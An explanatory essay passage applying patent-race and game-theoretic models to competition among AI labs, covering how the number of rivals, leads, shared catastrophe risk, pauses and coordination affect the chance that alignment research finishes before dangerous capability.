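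Competing labs overspend because each ignores that winning would take away the others' chance at the prize. Loury showed that if the number of firms is fixed and the invention is worth as much to society as to the winner, this leads each firm to invest more than is socially best. If anybody can enter, there may also be too many firms.

Even a wasteful race to develop an ordinary invention, such as a new drug, may be too slow, because the public often gains more from the invention than its maker does.

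With dangerously capable AI, the public value of speed may be negative. In the running example, alignment is late two times out of three, so the arrival of such AI is harmful on average if the loss from late alignment is more than half the gain from timely alignment. Even the pace that is best for the labs as a group would then be too fast for everyone else, unless the labs bear enough of the loss themselves.

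### A prize for second place

The founding models mostly assume that the winner takes everything. Reinganum also models a race where the other firms can imitate the invention at once and earn something from it. A larger payoff for imitators slows every firm down, because losing costs less. An extra rival may then reduce each firm's effort even if firms pay their costs during the race.

Both effects appear in the running example if each losing lab receives half as much as the winner. Each lab's hazard rate drops from 0.111 to 0.071 a year, which raises the chance that alignment comes first to 43.9 percent. Adding a fourth lab lowers that chance to 37.2 percent, even though each lab then works very slightly less.

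If latecomers earned as much as the winner, the three labs would slow down further, and alignment's chance would reach 56.6 percent. Each lab would bear the whole cost of its research while the others shared the benefit, so the labs would do less than half as much research as would suit them jointly. This is the reverse of the problem Loury described. Doraszelski describes the change as one from a preemption game into a waiting game. No lab would stop altogether, because it couldn't be sure that a rival would succeed.

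The reward for finishing second may affect the deadline for alignment research as much as the number of labs does. A lab that believes it can match a rival's breakthrough within a few months and still sell its own product has much less reason to hurry than one that expects to lose everything. A widespread belief that the first lab to automate its own research will stay ahead forever gives labs more reason to hurry, even if the belief is wrong.

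### Income before the finish

A firm in the standard patent race earns nothing until it succeeds. AI labs already sell their models, which changes the calculation in two ways.

A steady income makes a lab less eager for the race to end. Suppose each of the three labs earns 5 percent of the prize every year until someone wins. This income raises *V* and so lowers *P* − *V*, and alignment's chance rises from 33.3 to 39.0 percent.

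But a lab's income also depends on how good its models are, and research improves them. If *π*(*x*) is the income of a lab that does research at rate *x*, the best effort satisfies

*x* = *P* − *V* + *π*′(*x*),

where *π*′(*x*) is the extra income from a little more research. This term pushes the other way, and it may well be the larger effect, since business customers can switch to a better model fairly easily. It would also keep labs racing if nobody believed in a final prize at all. A law that took away the profits from superintelligence would reduce *P* but leave each lab with this year's customers to win.

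The formula *a*/(*a* + *c*) still holds, but economists' predictions about how *c* responds to rivals are less reliable here, because they come from models in which research earns money only at the end.

### When a tiny lead ends the race

A memoryless race has no leader, because past research doesn't affect a lab's chance of success. When past research does affect it, Fudenberg and colleagues found that even a very small lead can end the contest.

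In their model, a firm is either doing research or not at any moment, and its hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. A firm that stops has to leave for good. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if two firms carried on until the discovery, each would expect a loss.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 9 a year, and a lab working alone would take 9 years on average, with a hazard rate that rises linearly over time. Ignoring interest, a lab with no rival expects a profit of 100 − 81, or 19. If two labs start together, the race lasts 6.4 years on average. Each lab wins half the time and spends an average of 57, so each expects to lose 7.

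Now give one of them a lead of a single day. The argument then runs backwards from a later date.

1. After about 11 months of research by both labs, the costs of the early years lie behind them and carrying on is worthwhile even against a rival that never quits.
2. The leader reaches this point a day before the follower does. From then on, nothing the follower does can make the leader leave.
3. On that day the follower would still expect a loss from continuing, so it leaves.
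4. Both labs can foresee this from the start. The follower therefore gains nothing by spending 11 months in the race, and drops out immediately.

The follower gives up, despite having almost an even chance of winning, because it can never become the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues call this *ε-preemption*, after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Gilbert and Newbery, had already found the same result in races where luck plays no part.

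The result no longer holds if the follower can *leapfrog*, or move into the lead. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, research may have two stages, such as finding an idea and then turning it into a patentable design. A firm that is behind on the idea may still find it first, which can be enough to drive the former leader out. Second, firms may see one another's progress only after a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, ε-preemption returns.

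If preemption happened among AI labs, it would be good for alignment. A single lab with the costs and prize used in the table, paying its costs during the race, would take an expected 13 years to reach the capability, and alignment would come first 68.7 percent of the time. But the conditions for preemption seem to be absent. Several labs can earn money at once, they can conceal what they have built for months, and a new training method can put a lagging lab in front. So a small lead can't be relied on to calm the race.

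### Whether leaders or followers work harder

If nobody drops out, the pace depends on how labs react to being ahead or behind. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* and Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty*, both from 1987, divide research into memoryless stages and let firms vary their effort. According to Doraszelski's summary, the leader works harder than the follower, and a firm that falls behind tends to fall further behind.

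A small example shows why. Two labs must each pass two stages. Research at rate *x* again costs *x*²/2 a year, the prize is worth 1, and the interest rate is 10 percent.

| Position | Leader's hazard rate | Follower's hazard rate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, both with two stages left | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| One lab ahead by a stage | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Tied, both with one stage left | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

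The leader works nearly twice as hard as the follower because its next success wins the whole prize, while the follower's next success brings only a tie. From this position the leader wins 83 percent of the time. If the follower draws level, their combined effort nearly doubles. For anyone worried about the deadline, two labs level near the finish are therefore more dangerous than one with a clear lead.

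Doraszelski's own model leads to almost the opposite conclusion. It uses the hazard rate described earlier, which depends on accumulated knowledge as well as present effort. A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little more, so it can reduce its effort. The follower works harder because it has less knowledge to rely on.

The follower works harder than the leader at every stage of the race if each unit of knowledge adds no more to the hazard rate than the last. If each unit adds more than the last, the follower works less than the leader at first and harder later. In most of Doraszelski's cases, competition is also fiercest when the firms are unequal.

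How a firm responds to its rival's progress also depends on the size of the prize. In one case, Doraszelski found that each firm reduced its effort as its rival learned more if the prize was ten times smaller than usual, but increased it if the prize was ten times larger than usual. When a rival is about to win, a firm has less time left to spend money, so a brief, intense effort becomes worthwhile. If AI labs believe the prize is enormous, news of a rival's progress should make them hurry.

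The two kinds of model differ in how past work helps a competitor. In a staged race, finished work brings the prize nearer but doesn't help with the current stage. In Doraszelski's race, past work partly replaces present work. AI research fits neither description well, because a lab with a better model can use it to do more research per dollar. This resembles the case of growing returns to knowledge, in which leaders try to extend their lead at first and followers try to catch up later.

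There is some evidence from real industries that lagging firms try to catch up. Doraszelski cites four empirical studies in which the firm behind worked harder in at least some cases. There is also an anecdote about Intel. When the small company Transmeta unveiled a power-saving chip in 2000, Intel promised a version of its Pentium III that would match it by mid-2001, and new technologies that would put Intel ahead within a year or two after that. An anecdote like this can't show how often lagging firms give up, since firms seldom announce that they have left a race.

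### How far apart the AI labs are

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei writes that the leading American AI companies are usually at most a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. After several years of heavy spending, no company has pulled far enough ahead to drive the others out. This counts against both ε-preemption and the staged models' prediction of a steadily growing lead.

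Followers may stay close because they copy, so their closeness doesn't prove that they work harder. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies may steal algorithms or whole models, and that they *distil* American models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones.

Copying undermines the assumption that labs succeed independently. Suppose three labs depended so heavily on the same advances that they would all reach dangerous capability within weeks of one another. A fourth such lab would hardly change the capability date unless it contributed advances of its own. The fall from 33.3 to 27.3 percent therefore probably overstates the effect of one more imitator, though it may be a fair estimate for a lab that does original research.

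A gap in months may also be a poor measure of who is ahead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, more computing power means more researchers and experiments. A lab or country that slows down but keeps its chips could then regain its position faster than the gap in months suggests, so a short delay would be less dangerous for the leader.

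### What one lab's delay achieves

In November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to *pretraining*, the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The delay is substantial for Anthropic, but the deadline for alignment depends on whichever lab comes first.

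A simple rule gives the effect of a short delay. If one lab's date moves back by a time *s*, the expected date of the first arrival moves back by approximately

*s* · Pr(that lab would have been first).

The delay makes no difference if another lab would have won anyway. The rule holds even if hazard rates change over time, as long as the other labs don't react.

In the running example, with three equal labs, if one lab stopped all capability research for six weeks, the expected capability date would move back by 14 days and the chance that alignment comes first would rise by 0.4 percentage points. If all three labs stopped for six weeks, that chance would rise by 1.3 points.

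If the labs' arrival dates were predictable, the effect of halting one lab for six weeks would depend on whether it leads and by how much. If it led by two months, the halt would postpone the first arrival by six weeks. If it led by ten days, the halt would postpone the first arrival by only ten days, and if it were in second place, the date would not change.

Anthropic's actual delay was much less than a halt, because other research continued. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling, a six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days if research and development continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

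That is about 6 percent of the six weeks. Several things could make the figure so small:

- Researchers keep finding better algorithms during the pause and can use them all once training starts. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make this point about a different plan, a cap on how well pretrained models may perform. They expect a company that abandoned such a cap to catch up quickly, perhaps nearly to where it would have been.
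- The lab can go on improving the models it already has. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training of existing pretrained models would be enough to produce an AI that matches top human researchers in AI.
- Computing power keeps growing. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, who built a variant of the AI Futures Project's model, says that both versions assume growth of about 180 percent a year, whatever happens to AI progress. At that rate, a training run that starts six weeks late could use 13 percent more computing power.

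The rule gives a rough check on the size of the shift. If the delayed lab had a one-in-three chance of being first, and the pause slowed its progress by 18 percent for six weeks, the expected capability date would move by 2.5 days. The probability and the slowdown are only illustrative, and other pairs would give the same answer. For example, a lab certain to be first would need to slow by just 6 percent over the same six weeks.

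In the running example, a guaranteed head start of two and a half days adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success, while a lasting 1 percent increase in the rate of alignment research adds 0.2 points. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. On these figures, that move could easily matter more than the pause.

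A delay has a larger effect if a lab repeats it for every model. Anthropic has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Lifland estimates that this rule, if it lasted throughout the takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and finds that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because each generation of AI helps build the next, so lost time accumulates. Research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the delay.

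### How rivals might respond to a slower lab

The simple rule assumes that the other labs don't change their behaviour, which is reasonable over six weeks but not over years. If one of the three labs in the running example permanently halves its rate of capability research and the others carry on as before, alignment's chance rises from 33.3 to 37.5 percent.

In the founding models, most of the benefit survives even if the remaining two labs speed up to take advantage, as people often worry they would. Whether they do depends on when they pay. If they pay during the race, each slows down by about 4 percent because the danger of losing has shrunk, and alignment's chance reaches 38.2 percent. If they pay at the start, each invests about 5 percent more because the investment is more likely to pay off, and the chance is 36.6 percent.

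Races in which research accumulates are less reassuring, because slowing down may change which lab is ahead. In the two-stage example, the race is most intense when the labs are level, so a leader that lets its rival catch up triggers that phase, while a follower that slows down and leaves a clear leader helps to avoid it.

Copying helps a leading lab that slows down, because followers that depend on its models and ideas lose a source of progress. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for the United States to slow its own companies before reaching any agreement with China. In the extreme case, if no other lab could advance without the leader, a six-week halt by the leader would delay the capability date by six weeks instead of two.

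## Let labs trade safety for speed

In the model so far, labs have chosen only how fast to work. They couldn't gain time by skipping safety tests, and a lab that lost the race lost only its own investment. In AI, though, a careless winner might cause a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that destroys every lab's payoff. Whether that danger makes labs careful depends largely on what each lab believes its rivals will do if it holds back.

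### Inventions released too early

A milder form of the problem occurs with ordinary patents. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, model firms whose breakthroughs arrive at a constant hazard rate and can't be seen by anyone else. After a breakthrough, a firm improves its invention, with diminishing returns, until it files a patent, which ends the race. If it waits too long, a rival may file first, so firms may patent while further work would still be worthwhile.

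A firm may also file too late, because it ignores the research costs its rivals keep paying until the race ends. To see which effect was larger in one industry, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a more detailed model to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. The best research period was 43 percent longer than the one the firms chose. Weakening patents raised welfare by 46 percent when it reduced the number of firms the industry could support from four to two, but by only 5 percent when the number of firms stayed the same. These figures are rough because Hopenhayn and Squintani could not observe how quickly a new seed gained value and had to infer it from research times and rates of return.

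An AI system released too soon might harm everyone, including the firms that would have waited, whereas a seed patented too soon is only worse than it could have been.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the simple model of this problem that later work has extended. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score,

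*c* − *s*,

builds the first AI. The AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team receives 1 if its own AI is safe, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the teams' *enmity*. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Winning depends mostly on ability when *μ* is large and mostly on cutting corners when *μ* is small.

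Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. The equilibrium follows in four steps.

1. If all the teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*.
2. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing to a rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the gain is *εes*/*μ*.
3. The team might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous. This costs *ε*/*n*.
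4. The gain and the cost are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If this is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

With three teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, each team chooses a safety level of two-thirds, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster. The table shows how that chance changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know, with *μ* fixed at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
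|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 53.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0% | 5.4% | 7.3% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and with many teams a weak one is unlikely to win. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent.

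Knowledge of rivals is dangerous here because it reveals when a race is close. Suppose the best team leads by Δ in capability and chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team must choose a safety level at least Δ lower, so its payoff is at most *s* − Δ. If the second team lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore won't challenge the leader if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 10 percent.

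These results depend heavily on enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a disaster no worse than another team building safe AI. That might describe two hostile governments, but a company's employees would normally prefer losing the race to a disaster. At an enmity of 0.1, the chance of disaster is below 10 percent regardless of how much the teams know.

### When it helps to know about rivals

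In this model, the highest score wins even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck in a version with two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

e^(*mk*₁)/(e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)).

*m* measures how *decisive* a small lead is. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of its safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent if *m* is 2, and to 88 percent if *m* is 20. A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning more.

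Public information about capabilities now has two effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close take more risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In one of their examples, it is more dangerous for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own when *m* is above about 6, and safer when *m* is below that. States are still never worse off when neither knows even its own capability.

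The value of a small speed advantage depends on how research progresses. In a memoryless race between two labs, a lab that works 10 percent faster wins only 52 percent of the time, so it gains little from a small cut in safety. If the research instead requires a fixed amount of work, the same lab is certain to win. If AI progress has become more predictable, competition may have become more dangerous, even if the labs are no more eager to win than before.

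Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work. The United States later went ahead with its first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The case fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war in those years, so growing certainty wasn't the only change.

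A lab that loses the race can still cause a disaster, for example while testing its own system. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the overall risk too, and find that this makes both labs less careful. Precautions slow each lab as much as before, but now each lab controls only part of the risk. If the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally, enmity is 1 and neither lab knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions counted.

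### Speed and safety from the same budget

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival.

If the industry's total resources are fixed and more firms share them, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. A simplified example, which ignores dates, shows why. Let each lab's chance of being first equal its share of all spending on speed, and let the chance that its AI is safe equal the share of its budget it spends on safety. Safe AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every lab *D*. In equilibrium, each of *N* labs spends a share

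(*N* − 1)/(*N*(1 + *D*) + *N* − 1)

of its budget on speed, which is also the chance of catastrophe. If *D* is 1, that chance is 20 percent with two labs, 25 percent with three and 29 percent with five. A lab with more rivals is less likely to win at its present speed, so it has less reason to protect the prize and more reason to chase it.

Each lab's expected payoff from this race is zero with three labs and −0.14 with five. Even with five, no lab gains by leaving, because the other four would still create a 27 percent chance of catastrophe and the lab that left would have no chance of winning the prize.

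Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a more extreme form of this behaviour. In their model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for firms when the market is below a critical size and a negative one when it is above, but firms race even when the value is negative. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could also explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

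When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the chance that it causes a catastrophe falls if the market is below the critical size and rises if it is above. A plausible reason is that firms spend some of the extra money on safety when they expect a valuable prize, but spend it on keeping up when they are racing only because the others are.

With only a few labs, limiting computing power would delay the capability date but might leave each lab with less to spend on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a cautious public project can also help in some circumstances, because its presence can encourage private firms to slow down. These conclusions assume that labs can move resources freely between speed and safety. In practice, many safety researchers could not quickly become capability researchers,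 and some of their work also improves the product.

### When the shared loss cancels

Tan's model of two developers leads to a more surprising claim: however large the shared loss is, it has no effect on the decision to deploy. Let *V* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, *π* the chance that it is safe and *D* the loss to each developer if it is not. A follower receives a share *S* of the value. The payoffs are

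leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The loss term (1 − *π*)*D* is the same in both. When Tan sets the payoffs equal to find the point at which a developer is indifferent between leading and following, the term drops out. A developer deploys once *V* exceeds

*V*ₚ = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

A developer that considered only whether deployment was worth the risk would wait until the leader's payoff was positive, which requires *V* to exceed

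*V*ₛ = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*).

Tan calls the range between *V*ₚ and *V*ₛ the *suicide region*. A developer in this region deploys a system at an expected loss because it expects a larger loss if the other developer deploys first.

Suppose the winner takes everything, *I* is 6, *D* is 100 and *π* is 60 percent. The suicide region then runs from 10 to about 77. If AGI is worth 50, the leader's expected payoff is −16 and the follower's is −40. Doubling *D* changes these to −56 and −80, so leading is still better by 24. It also widens the suicide region, which now runs from 10 to about 143.

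The algebra is right, but it compares deploying now with letting a rival deploy now and omits the option of both waiting. Suppose both developers waited six years while safety research raised *π* from 60 to 85 percent, at the learning rate used earlier, and each then had an even chance of leading. Ignoring interest, each would expect a gain of 3.6 instead of a loss. A developer that thinks its rival would wait too has a good reason to hold back, especially as *D* rises. Tan's result therefore applies to a race in which the rival's deployment is imminent and nothing can prevent it.

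The cancellation also requires both developers to expect the same loss and the same risk from either system. If a developer believes that its own system is safer, the shared loss makes it hurry. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and writes it as

*D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival).

In the example, if the rival's system has a 50 percent chance of being safe, leading is better by 34 when *D* is 100 and by 44 when *D* is 200. So the developers most worried about catastrophe may be the most eager to finish first, provided they trust themselves more than they trust their rivals. By contrast, a developer that gives the rival's system a 70 percent chance of being safe would let the rival go first if *D* were 300.

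Tan considers two ways to remove the suicide region. The first is a private penalty for deploying an unsafe system, which does not cancel out because only the leader pays it. The penalty would have to be 2*D*, deposited by the developer in advance because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe. Tan admits that no company or government could afford this, though a smaller penalty would still help. The second is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need a guaranteed 47 percent, which is close to the equal split that would remove any reason to lead.

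### How much a shared loss restrains the labs

The running example shows what lies between full restraint and none. Take the three labs from before, which pay for research as they go, and add an expected loss *K* to each of them if any lab reaches dangerous capability before alignment is ready. The prize *P* already allows for the chance that a catastrophe destroys it. A lab's best research rate is now

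*x* = *P* − *K* − *V*,

where *V* is again the value of still being in the race. But *V* has fallen too, because a rival may cause the same loss. With a combined capability rate of *c*, the part of *K* that still affects the lab's decision is

(*r* + *a*)/(*r* + *a* + *c*).

This is what the lab gains by not causing the loss itself. It may still suffer the loss later, which is less bad when discounted at the interest rate *r*, or alignment may come first and prevent it. At the example's original rates, the labs count 39 percent of the loss. They would count only 13 percent if alignment had no chance of arriving. If a rival were about to finish, *c* would be very large and the share would be close to zero, as in Tan's model.

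The table gives the chance that alignment comes first.

| Expected loss to each lab, as a share of the prize | Labs competing | Labs choosing their speeds together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 51.6% |
| 25% | 36.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 100% |
| 75% | 53.2% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% |

A figure of 100 percent means that every lab stops capability research until alignment is ready, which assumes that alignment is solvable and that work on it continues at the same rate. Labs acting together would stop once the expected loss to each reached 18 percent of the prize, while competing labs carry on until it reaches about 88 percent. Between those two levels, competing labs continue a race that they would all be better off stopping.

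With no chance of alignment, labs could keep racing until the loss from a catastrophe was 1.7 times the prize, even though the winner would then lose more than it gained. But once the loss exceeds the prize, there is a second equilibrium in which nobody races, because a lab that expects the others to stop does not want to cause the catastrophe itself.

This helps to reconcile Tan's model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since their model describes developers before a race begins and Tan's describes a race already under way. In the running example, the labs' expectations matter more than the starting point, because the same payoffs can support both outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh also find restraint in some conditions. In their model, firms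 can pause in response to each other, and two tied firms pause when they are not too far above the safety threshold but race when they are farther above it.

Gan's estimate of how much the shared danger restrains real labs also falls between the extremes. In the version with three racing labs, each counts only a third of the catastrophe hazard its own speed adds. A month's delay loses 0.25 percent to interest, so without a prize for being first, a lab would accept another month whenever it lowered cumulative hazard by more than 0.0075. At the assumed racing pace, another month would lower it by 0.083, eleven times as much. Gan attributes the remaining hurry to the contest for the prize, and chooses the strength of that contest to match the assumed pace. The calculation shows how strongly labs must want to win if they behave as the model assumes, but it isn't separate evidence that they do.

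Requiring labs to do more safety work has a limited effect if they can still race. In Gan's model, requiring every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety research, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. If a common rule set the pace instead, the chance would be 4 percent.

### An experiment with small stakes

All these models assume that labs calculate their best response to one another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. Each played one of two companies racing to develop a technology.

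In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and earned them more money right away. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a £2 prize, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum that differed between groups.

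| Maximum chance of a setback | Unsafe choices, from the second round on |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The planned comparison, between the 60 and 90 percent groups, showed no significant difference. People who preferred riskier gambles in a separate task did not make more unsafe choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, and its players chose the unsafe option more often.

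The high rate of unsafe choices in the 90 percent group is striking because those choices were so costly. In a race of average length, two players in that group who always chose safe development would expect to earn about £1.18 each, while two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 14 pence each. But in the 10 percent group, two players who always chose unsafe development would do slightly better than two who always chose safe development.

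Players responded more clearly to their opponents than to the level of risk. A player's odds of making an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. This analysis was exploratory, and because each choice depends on everything earlier in the race, it doesn't prove that one unsafe choice caused the next.

The experiment gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title, that trailing makes people reckless, and only in some situations. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again.

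Applying the results to AI labs is harder still. People playing for £2 can show that the urge to match a rival doesn't require an enormous prize or an unusual taste for risk, but not how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake, months to decide, and employees and regulators who might object.

The experiment also leaves out the shared catastrophe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so losing the race protected a player, whereas a lab that holds back is still exposed to its rivals' mistakes. We therefore can't tell from the results whether a shared loss cancels in practice. A closer test would make both players lose their earnings whenever either had a setback, and measure whether they became more or less careful.

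## Let labs observe each other and slow down

A lab that would slow down if its rivals did the same needs a way to know whether they have. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard when both sides want it. In their model, a firm can stop but never restart. Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, lets firms pause and resume at any time. In Gan's model of the prize and the shared hazard, each lab picks one pace and keeps it, so no lab can respond to another.

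| | Permanent stops | Reversible pauses | One fixed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Two | Two | Three in the main example |
| State of the race | Each firm's technology level | Each firm's capability, and a safety threshold | Each lab's capability, computing power and safety knowledge |
| Choice | When to stop | Speed at every moment | Share of computing power for capability research |
| Source of danger | Advancing the leading technology | Being above the safety threshold, even while paused | Having capable AI and making it more capable |
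| Main result | Prompt news of a stop limits how far the race goes | Firms race or wait for safety, depending on the hazard | Labs finish in 18 months instead of 69 |

### How far two firms go before they stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leader advances, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good, at a hazard rate *λ*(*t*) that depends on the leader's technology level *t*. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

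Suppose the firms are level at *t*, and one considers going a little further while the other stands still. Write *m*(*t*, *t*) for the proportional rate at which its profit would grow. Going further is worthwhile only while

*m*(*t*, *t*) > *λ*(*t*).

The first level at which this fails is a ceiling. If each firm sees the other's stop immediately, neither ever passes it:

1. A firm at the ceiling whose rival has already stopped gains nothing by continuing, so it stops too.
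2. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops at the ceiling, its rival will follow at once.
3. Stopping together is better than racing on, which adds danger and lets the rival's progress eat into profits.

The race also has a floor, which is the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The floor holds because the model assumes that further progress is never worth less to a firm when its rival is more advanced.

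The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a market. If one unit of technology takes a year, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. The chance of disaster is 44 percent by the floor, at 1.9 years, and 78 percent by the ceiling, at 3.5 years. In the equilibrium they construct for these values, both firms continue to the ceiling. If better technology didn't win market share, both would stop after a year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster.

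### Slow news and low trust

Suppose that news of a stop takes time to reach the rival. The firm that stops first loses customers to its rival, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, each firm does better to keep racing as long as the other does. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in it. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

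In an example with a constant hazard rate *λ*, let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *r* the interest rate. Endless racing can persist if the average delay is longer than

(*λ* − *α* + *β*)/(*rα*).

With Fudenberg and Koh's values, the hazard rate is 1 a year, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25 and the interest rate *r* is 0.1, so the limit is 15 years. AI labs would surely notice sooner than that if a rival stopped. Even with an interest rate of 50 percent, the limit is 3 years, so a delay in noticing is, by itself, a weak explanation for endless racing in this example.

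When news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop, but each would like to stop second and keep the small lead it gains in the meantime. They overshoot the ceiling by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm is rational with some probability and otherwise never stops. The table uses the same values and an average delay of two years.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do |
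|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Never stop, in every equilibrium |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Either stop together at once or never stop |
| Above 17.4% | Can stop together at once, and are unlikely to race forever |

In the middle range, a firm will stop if it expects its rival to stop at the same time, but it won't stop first. In the top range, it would stop first rather than let the race continue. If each firm has an even chance of being rational, two rational firms race forever at most 4.4 percent of the time.

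These thresholds are low because a race in this example leads to disaster within a year on average, so even a small chance of ending it is worth a lot. The 4.4 percent figure also applies only to pairs of rational firms. If each firm has an even chance of being one that never stops, then in three cases out of four at least one of the two never stops, and disaster is certain whatever the other does.

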